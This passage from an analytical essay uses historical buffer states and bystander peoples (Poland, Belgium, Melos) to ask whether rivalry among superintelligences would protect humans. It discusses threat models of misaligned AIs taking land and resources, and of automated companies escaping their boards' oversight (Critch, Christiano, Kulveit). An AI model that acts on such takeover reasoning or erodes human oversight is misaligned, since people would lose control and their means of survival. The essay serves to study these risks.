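While the rivalry lasted, these peoples had much to bargain with. They supplied furs, controlled the routes inland and, at Niagara, made up about a quarter of the attacking force. Superintelligences might need nothing comparable from humans. Their rivalry might also end much sooner than the one between France and Britain, leaving humans little time to learn to play them against each other.

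### The partitions of Poland

Poland-Lithuania was a large European kingdom with an army and embassies, but as a state it fared worse than the Haudenosaunee. Russia dominated it in the 1760s. Russian troops had backed the election of its king, Stanisław August, in 1764, and Catherine the Great preferred to control the whole country through him.

In 1768 Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and its victories alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, didn't want to be dragged into a war between Russia and Austria. He pressed for a deal in which Russia would take land from Poland instead of the Ottomans, and Austria and Prussia would take some too. In 1772 the three powers took nearly a third of Poland's territory. Russia got the largest area and Austria the most people. Prussia got a smaller strip that joined two parts of its kingdom. Since the shares seemed roughly equal,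 each power could grow without frightening the others.

Poland then signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that gave it a more effective government. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, arguing that the new constitution had changed the state it had promised to defend. The next year Prussia and Russia took large shares of Poland's remaining territory. After the Poles revolted in 1794, the three powers divided the rest, and Poland did not regain independence for more than a century.

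Rivalry seems to have made things worse for Poland. Without rivals to satisfy, Russia might well have kept controlling an undivided Poland through a weak king. In *Buffer zones*, Rajan Menon and Jack Snyder note a similar logic in the late nineteenth-century scramble for Africa. British naval dominance had supported indirect rule there, and the scramble followed the decline of that dominance. If AIs behaved the same way, a dominant one might leave humans some self-government because it was in no hurry, while rival AIs would rush to take whatever the others might take.

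Rivalry did later help restore Poland. Napoleon set up a Polish duchy in 1807 as an ally against the powers that had divided the country. In 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom, partly to recruit Polish soldiers to fight Russia. By the end of 1918 all three partitioning empires had collapsed and Poland was independent.

Poland could return as a state because most of its people had survived under foreign rule. The partitioning powers wanted taxpayers and recruits as well as land. An AI that wanted only the land would have no such reason to keep the inhabitants alive. If they died, a later change in the balance of power could not bring them back.

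### Belgium's guarantee

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. Britain didn't want France to control the coast facing it, and France didn't want a hostile kingdom on its northern border. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia recognised Belgium's independence and guaranteed its permanent neutrality. Unlike Melos, which had only declared itself neutral, Belgium had a promise from the powers most likely to invade it.

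In 1866 France sought Prussia's support for taking Belgium, and the French ambassador left a written draft of the deal with Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister. Bismarck kept it until France and Prussia went to war in 1870, then gave it to *The Times*. Britain signed new treaties with both sides, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded, and neither did. The episode fits Davidson's hope that one misaligned AI might inform on another, although Bismarck waited four years, until exposing the plan suited him.

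On 2 August 1914, Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let German troops through to attack France. It offered to respect Belgium's independence, pay for any damage and leave when the war was over. If Belgium resisted, Germany would treat it as an enemy. Belgium refused, as Melos had refused Athens. Germany invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany that night.

For Belgians, the guarantee was a mixed success. Germany occupied nearly the whole country for four years, and its soldiers killed more than 5,000 civilians in the first few months. But Britain, unlike Sparta, fought, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918. Historians disagree about whether British leaders fought more to defend Belgium or to stop Germany from dominating Europe. If the second motive mattered more, Belgium was fortunate to lie on the Channel coast, where Britain could not tolerate another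 great power.

The neighbouring Netherlands was also neutral and escaped invasion in that war. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, had decided to leave it alone because Germany could import goods through Dutch ports if Britain blockaded German ones. An invasion would have ended the neutrality that made those ports useful. But Germany invaded both countries in 1940.

Rivals can also agree to deny one another a territory without protecting the people in it. In 1884 and 1885, European powers and the United States recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of the Congo, partly because the Europeans preferred him to their rivals. His agents used forced labour, killing and mutilation to collect rubber.

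The nearest equivalent to Belgium in a world of rival AIs might be a chip factory or power grid that no AI could allow another to control. The AIs might accept human ownership of the site as a compromise. That would protect the people who ran it, as long as the AIs could not find a neutral machine to replace them.

### How often buffer states disappear

A buffer state is a state that lies between two rivals. Both may want it to stay independent, but each has to worry that the other will seize it. Suppose each rival values an independent buffer at 10, seizing it first at 6, and losing it to the other at minus 20. If p is the chance that the other will seize it, leaving it alone is worth

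10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

Seizing the buffer is therefore better whenever p is above about 13 per cent. Two rivals who would both prefer to leave it alone could still race to take it.

In *Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers* (2022), Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues analyse a game in which a passive player, the buffer, sits between two aggressive players that can declare war. They find three kinds of outcome: peace in which the buffer survives, peace in which it does not, and a single surviving player. Belgium between 1839 and 1914 resembles the first and Poland the second. Eastern North America after 1815 comes close to the third, though Britain kept Canada.

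Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested whether real buffer states were more vulnerable. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She used event history analysis, which estimates how various conditions raise or lower a state's risk of dying in a given year. She found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, that violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945, and that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival.

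According to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article, 50 of 202 states died after 1816, 35 of them violently. A buffer state's yearly risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states, and its risk of death of any kind was about 3.1 times theirs. Having allies made no clear difference, possibly because states in danger are the ones that look for allies.

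If an ordinary state has a 0.5 per cent chance of violent death each year, it has about a 22 per cent chance of dying that way within fifty years. A buffer state with 2.4 times the yearly risk has about a 45 per cent chance.

Territorial disputes, rather than rivalry, might explain this pattern, since they could both turn neighbours into rivals and lead them to take over the state between them. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tested this explanation and found no support for it, but found strong support for the idea that buffer states are in more danger. It also found that buffer states lose more wars, which accounts for part of the danger.

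That study covered "territorial contenders", groups that control land whether or not anyone recognises them as states. Fazal's sample, by contrast, includes only states with diplomatic recognition and, according to the notes, at least 500,000 people, so the Haudenosaunee would not have qualified. In a note on a book by Lemke that uses data on contenders since 1810, the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch writes that many propositions about the death of states also apply to contenders.

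These findings count against the hope that rivalry protects the weak, but they don't show how the weak would fare under a power with no rivals. Fazal compares states that lay between rivals with other states, and most of those other states also existed alongside several great powers. Her method couldn't be applied to a world empire, which would have no independent states to count.

The loss of a state is also much less final than the loss of a people. Fazal writes in her 2022 essay that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance made this more likely. One of her examples is Paraguay, which lost a war in 1870 to an alliance of its rival neighbours Argentina and Brazil. The allies had secretly agreed to take disputed land from Paraguay, and the war killed a large share of its population. After the victory, Brazil opposed some of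 Argentina's claims to keep it from gaining too much. Their rivalry helped Paraguay survive as a country, but it had not prevented the wartime deaths.

### Why states stopped disappearing after 1945

Violent deaths of states became rare just as the United States and the Soviet Union became rivals. Fazal gives several reasons for the change, and the rivalry is only one of them, so the change may support the hope that rival superintelligences would restrain one another less than it seems to. The great powers feared another world war, especially a nuclear one. Trade let countries obtain foreign resources without conquest. States also adopted a norm against taking one another's territory, and the United States, by far the strongest victor of the Second World War, wanted to enforce it.

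She thinks governments had mostly selfish reasons to accept this norm, since disputes over territory had caused so many wars. The United States could also support it more easily because it had already finished its own conquests, including those of Native American land. AIs might similarly agree to respect existing boundaries once they had taken what they wanted, which would benefit humans only if humans still held something by then.

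The norm protected borders more than the people inside them. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government but took no land. The United States did not go to war to stop it. Hungary survived as a state but stayed under Soviet control for another three decades.

Fazal, in *State Death*, finds that buffer states can also survive when something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives for conquest, but that such cases are rare. Siam, now Thailand, was one. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina and kept its independence, but gave up territory to Britain and France.

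### When no one stops the strongest power

Weaker peoples who depend on a rivalry also need it to last. Many scholars of international relations expect it to, because they think states will combine against any power that threatens to dominate the rest, which they call balancing. Most of the support for this idea comes from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tested it against evidence from earlier periods and other regions.

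The book has eight case studies, which include ancient Assyria, India, China and Rome, the Americas before European conquest, and early modern East Asia. It tests whether states usually balance against a would-be dominant power, and whether having two or more great powers is therefore the normal condition. It also uses a larger database to compare how many decades different regions spent with one, two or more great powers. This comparison measures how long balances lasted, not what share of attempts at balancing failed. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that much of the conventional wisdom "does not survive contact with non-European evidence".

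In China, seven major states fought one another for more than two centuries before one of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. The six sometimes allied against Qin, but it broke up their alliances with bribes and separate deals. Each state also had a reason to let its neighbours do the fighting. Premise 2 could therefore hold when superintelligences first appear and fail later, even if every AI but the strongest would be safer with a balance of power. People who had won good terms by threatening to join a rival would lose those terms when that rival fell, as the Haudenosaunee did after they helped drive out France.

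### Taking and persuading

The peoples who did best had something that an empire could get only with their consent, or that an invasion would have destroyed.

| Case | What the powers wanted | Could they take it by force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee, 1701–59 | Fighters, trade and neutrality | No | Gifts and much freedom of action |
| Great Lakes nations after 1815 | Land | Yes | Forced removal of many nations |
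| Poland, 1772–95 | Land, taxpayers and recruits | Yes | Partition |
| Belgium, 1839–1914 | A coast and a border that no rival held | Yes, at the risk of war with a guarantor | Independence, then invasion |
| Netherlands, 1914–18 | A neutral route for trade | No | Neutrality |

Premise 4 requires that some rival gain from treating humans well. For that to hold, the rival must gain more by winning humans' cooperation than by taking what they have. Owning valuable things isn't enough, because Poland owned them too, and a superintelligence could take many things that an eighteenth-century empire had to ask for.

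Rivalry sometimes also let weaker peoples buy weapons to defend themselves. Ethiopia obtained rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Humans might similarly get defences against one AI from another. But the Ethiopians could test a rifle before relying on it, while humans might be unable to check a superintelligence's work for the hidden faults that Ruthenis warns about.

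## Humans as bystanders whom no rival cares about

The Melians asked to be left alone as neutrals, and Athens destroyed them partly because other people were watching. Humans among superintelligences might instead be bystanders whose fate matters to none of the powers. This could be less frightening than it sounds, since most creatures that people ignore go on living. But rivalry would probably make indifferent AIs more dangerous, because fighting can wreck what humans need and competition leaves the AIs with less to spare for anyone else.

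### Why Athens refused

The Melians ask the Athenian envoys to accept them as "friends instead of enemies, but allies of neither side." The envoys refuse. Thucydides has them reply that Melian hostility would hurt Athens less than Melian friendship, because Athens's subjects would take the friendship as proof of its weakness and the hostility as proof of its power.

The Melians ask whether those subjects see no difference between a city that has nothing to do with Athens and cities that are mostly Athenian colonies or conquered rebels. The envoys answer that their subjects don't think about who is in the right, and assume that any city still independent is strong enough to resist and that Athens leaves it alone out of fear. Melos was a weak island and Athens ruled the sea, so Melian independence was especially embarrassing.

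Athens had little to gain from Melos's money. A warship's crew then cost about a talent a month in wages, so the thirty Athenian ships cost about thirty talents a month, as much as Melos would have paid in two years at the fifteen talents a year Athens had once demanded. Most of the ships soon went home, and Athens eventually got land for 500 colonists, but a power interested only in revenue would have had better uses for the fleet. Athens might well have stayed away if it had had no subjects to impress.

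Melos is therefore a poor example of indifference. For an AI to share the envoys' motive, it would need followers who took human independence as a sign of its weakness. Weaker AIs under its rule might do so if humans openly defied it and went unpunished. They would be less likely to if humans seemed irrelevant, because a ruler that leaves irrelevant creatures alone doesn't look weak.

### Whether Melos was neutral at all

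The Melians were already open enemies of Athens by 416, so in the dialogue they are asking to become neutral again. Some historians doubt that they were ever strictly neutral, because their gift of silver to Sparta may have come before the Athenian raid. Melos's unpaid tribute may also have led some Athenians to see the island as a rebellious subject.

The Greeks had some idea of what neutrality required. Robert Bauslaugh's *The Concept of Neutrality in Classical Greece* (1991) argues that they recognised it as a real status, although states at war often ignored it. The Athenian envoys don't accuse Melos of breaking the rules of neutrality. They say at the start that they won't pretend to be attacking because the Melians wronged them, and they ask the Melians not to plead that they never joined Sparta. But Thucydides wrote those lines, and they suit his picture of Athens as a power that has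 given up on justice.

The dispute affects how harshly we should judge Athens, but it doesn't make Melos a better model for bystanders. If Melos was helping Sparta, Athens had even more reason to care which side it was on.

### People whom neither side counted

Other victims of the war were closer to being bystanders. According to Thucydides, at the start of the war the Spartans killed everyone they caught at sea, allies of Athens and neutrals alike. In 430 BC Athens captured several Peloponnesian envoys on their way to Persia and executed them without trial, partly in revenge for the Athenian and allied traders whom the Spartans had killed this way. Thucydides doesn't mention anyone taking revenge for the neutrals.

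Sparta may not have been wholly indifferent to these people. A neutral merchant could have been carrying grain to Athens, and finding out where a ship is going takes time. But a power that gives strangers no weight won't check if doing so is even slightly inconvenient.

Three years later the Spartan admiral Alcidas killed most of the prisoners he had taken along the coast of Asia Minor. Exiles from Samos told him that this was a poor way to free Greece, because the dead had never fought him and he would lose more friends than he won. He then released some of the survivors. Rivalry helped these prisoners because their cities might have come over to Sparta. The same argument would not have helped people whose cities neither side wanted.

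The people of Mycalessus, a small town in Boeotia, died mainly because soldiers happened to be passing. In 413 BC Athens hired 1,300 Thracians for its war in Sicily, but they arrived too late to sail, and Athens sent them home to save their wages. The Athenian who led them had orders to do the enemy whatever harm he could on the way. The Thracians broke into Mycalessus at daybreak and killed everyone they found, including the children in a school. The town was on the enemy's side, but it had played no part in anyone's plans.

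### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A more hopeful argument starts from how humans treat other species. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than killing them all, and hardly think about plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, since the species people treat in these ways far outnumber those they have wiped out. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to kill humans, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them, so it would not in itself make a catastrophe more likely.

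The bees' safety depends on their usefulness, and human work may become less valuable to an AI. Even useful bees aren't entirely safe, because farmers who need them also kill many with pesticides meant for other insects.

The point about ability leaves out the value of what the weaker party occupies. Suppose an AI needs 500 units of resources to clear people off some land, or 100 to keep out of their way if they stay. If the land would be worth 300 units to it, the AI gives up 400 in total by letting them stay, so it lets them stay. Now suppose the AI becomes ten times as capable, so that clearing people takes 50 units and avoiding them takes 10. The land is still worth 300, so the AI would give up 310 units by letting them stay, and it clears them off for 50.

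Swimmers can easily avoid jellyfish because they don't want to build anything in that patch of sea. An AI that wanted to build on Earth would find humans harder to avoid, because farms alone cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and cities tend to be near fresh water, ports and power lines. So humans may not be able to take much reassurance from the thousands of deep-ocean species that people ignore.

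People who make the hopeful argument accept that indifference can be very destructive. Many rainforest species have died out because people wanted the land, without anyone having a view about the animals. They also accept that much depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would be a disaster for humans, while one that wanted only to master the board game Go might hardly affect them.

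But when an AI has rivals, its goal has less effect on how much it tries to acquire. A lone AI that loved Go might be content with one data centre. If another AI could seize that data centre, the Go-loving AI would also want power stations, factories and weapons, much like an AI with any other goal. It might instead stay small and hide, as Wenger suggests, but only if hiding were safer than growing.

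*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers invasive species a better comparison for AI than predators. A predator depends on its prey and lives differently from it, whereas developers design AI systems to do what humans now do. When an invasive species with large advantages takes over a native species' way of life, the native species usually ends up with a smaller role, if it survives. The comparison isn't exact, because machines don't eat, but they can use the land and energy that people need to grow food.

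### What a war between AIs would damage

A lone AI has no rival to fight, but if several AIs went to war, their obvious targets would be power stations, chip factories and communication cables. Cities depend on the same electricity to pump water and keep food cold. A machine can sit in storage until the power comes back, but people die after a few days without water.

The risk of war grows quickly with the number of AIs, because any two of them might fight. If each pair has an independent 1 per cent chance of going to war each year, the chance of at least one war within ten years is about 10 per cent with two AIs, 26 per cent with three and 99 per cent with ten. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since an AI that attacks one rival exposes itself to the others. But each new rival would still add possible wars.

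Humans might be safer in one respect as bystanders than as allies. A plague doesn't hurt machines, so an AI would gain nothing by using one against a rival unless that rival needed people or cared about them. Bengio and colleagues point out that even friendly superintelligences might be unable to protect people from such an attack. The friendly AIs could design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it could take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

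AIs that faithfully served human owners could also start a war by mistake. Suppose two governments let their AIs threaten automatic retaliation, and each AI sincerely advises that the threat will deter the other side. A single false alarm could then start a war too fast for anyone to stop. An AI powerful enough to fight such a war seems likely to be good at predicting one and to warn its owners, but leaders might also trust an AI's judgement about threats because it was brilliant at other things.

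Wars between people have had mixed effects on the animals around them. During Mozambique's civil war, which ended in 1992, soldiers hunted for meat and ivory in Gorongosa National Park, and the park lost more than 90 per cent of its large animals. In Korea, rivalry had the opposite effect. Since 1953 the two sides have kept each other's farmers and builders out of most of a strip four kilometres wide, and rare cranes now spend the winter there, though neither government intended to help them.

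Humans might survive as cranes do in Korea's demilitarized zone, on land that no AI would let another use. Some buffer states lasted for similar reasons. But the cranes would lose their refuge if the Koreas fought over the zone, and possibly also if they made peace and developed it. People living in such a gap would also need breathable air and clean water from outside it.

### What it costs to spare people

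Even if rival AIs never fight, competition can harm humans by putting any AI that spends resources on them at a disadvantage. In his talk "Can goodness compete?" (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether good values are a handicap. The strategy-stealing assumption, proposed by the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano, is one reason to think they aren't. Under this assumption, an AI that wants people to flourish can gather resources in exactly the same way as one that wants paperclips. The two need to behave differently only at the end, when they decide how to use what they have.

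Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false, partly because an AI with good values may have to protect "frail biological humans", a weakness its rivals lack. It can wait until it has won to build a paradise, but people need breathable air in the meantime. It could keep records of their DNA or brains and recreate them later, though few people would regard that as protection.

The size of the handicap depends on whether the cost of sparing people is paid once or slows the AI's growth. Suppose sparing humans makes an AI grow 1 per cent more slowly than an indifferent rival of the same initial size. Each time the rival doubles, the first AI completes only 0.99 of a doubling. After n doublings, the rival is larger by a factor of

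2^(0.01 × n).

If sparing humans instead uses up 1 per cent of the AI's resources once, and the remainder grows at the same rate as the rival's resources, the gap stays at about 1 per cent.

| Rival's doublings | Rival's relative size if sparing humans costs 1% of resources once | If it slows growth by 1% | If it slows growth by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| 30 | 1.01 times | 1.23 times | 8 times |
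| 100 | 1.01 times | 2 times | 1,024 times |

A hundred doublings is a very long way off. An AI that started with a one-gigawatt data centre would be using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 27 doublings, and as much as the Sun's entire output after about 58. If it grew 1 per cent faster than an AI that spared humans, it would be about 1.2 times as large as that AI after 27 doublings and 1.5 times as large after 58. Today's leading AI companies compete across gaps of about that size. It would be much more serious if sparing humans slowed an AI's growth by 10 per cent, since its rival would be more than six times as large by the time the rival used as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

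An AI could leave people a fixed area of farmland, with its water and sunlight, and build everywhere else. This would be a one-off loss to the AI. A restraint that applied to each new step would slow its growth, for example if it had to give people 1 per cent of its output every year instead of reinvesting it, check every new factory for pollution, or wait for human permission before it built.

A limit on total size would put an AI at an even greater disadvantage. An AI that cared about people might need such a limit to keep its machines from overheating the Earth. A rival that ignored the limit would double its lead each time it doubled in size, unless the first AI could expand in space.

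An AI would therefore lose the least by sparing people if they asked for a reserve and gave up any claim to a growing income or a veto. But a reserve protects them only from the AI that grants it. If ten AIs each produced a tenth of the world's heat and one stopped growing, it couldn't keep the reserve cool while the other nine kept growing.

Rivalry can also make an AI that cares a little about humans behave as if it didn't care at all. Suppose it would give up to 2 per cent of its resources to keep people alive, and doing so takes 1 per cent. If it had no rivals, it would keep them alive. But if falling 1 per cent behind a rival would raise its chance of losing everything by two percentage points, its total expected loss would be about 3 per cent, and it would let them die. If every AI had to give up the same 1 per cent, none would fall behind, and this one would keep people alive.

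Such an agreement would be easiest among AIs that all cared a little. A paperclip-maximiser might sign too, but it would want compensation for its 1 per cent. Carlsmith also considers "locust-like" AIs. These want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, so he thinks others would have to prevent them from arising or growing powerful. He worries about how much central control that would take.

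### Self-running companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a disaster of this kind in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies start using software that can manage their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and utilities, and eventually they can run without human help. Their former workers get generous retirement packages.

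For a while people receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to take the companies to court because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals don't include human survival, the companies are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The machines then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

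No AI in the story attacks anyone. Critch retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company might therefore change nothing. He recommends both building AIs that strongly want humans to survive and reducing the pressure to compete.

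Christiano replied that the AIs in the story are misaligned in the ordinary way. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could compete just as hard, but it would spend the proceeds on them. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to get them oxygen as other AIs worked to get electricity for factories.

He also thought competition would eliminate generous companies very slowly. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income and one participant reinvests only 95 per cent. He estimated that this participant would lose about half its share by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times. If growth is proportional to investment, it would lose a little under a third, so the decline would be even slower than he estimated.

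Critch answered that the loss of control would come in small steps. A company's board would at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to make sure it was doing what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would hold fewer, while wishing that every other board would stop cutting theirs. Christiano thought an AI that drifts towards killing its owners when they aren't checking was a central example of misalignment.

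Another participant doubted that governments would let things go so far, arguing that the United States and China, being only two countries, could bargain with each other, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race to loosen their control of AI until humans died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3 per cent at most.

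Christiano's argument seems stronger than Critch's when the AIs serve people. Keeping the air breathable would take very little of a rich bloc's resources, and its members would badly want it. But his reply doesn't apply to misaligned superintelligences, which have no shareholders to look after. If none of them cares about people, Critch's story could end the same way even without its companies and boards.

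### How people could become bystanders

Humans are not bystanders today, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over these institutions through a series of ordinary improvements in AI, without a hostile system or a sudden leap. According to the paper, that loss could be an existential catastrophe, and preventing it would probably take international coordination, regulation and much more research.

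A government that competes with others might replace its soldiers with machines because its neighbours have done so. It might then raise most of its revenue from AI companies because they produce most of the wealth. Each change would make it a little stronger against its rivals and give it a little less reason to listen to its citizens. The Melians knew when they had to decide because envoys demanded an answer, but citizens who lost their influence this way might never face such a moment.

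*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for twenty years while governments still needed their citizens, people would have time to secure rights that were hard to take away. But rivalry makes a deliberate pause less likely, because each power would want the others to stop first.
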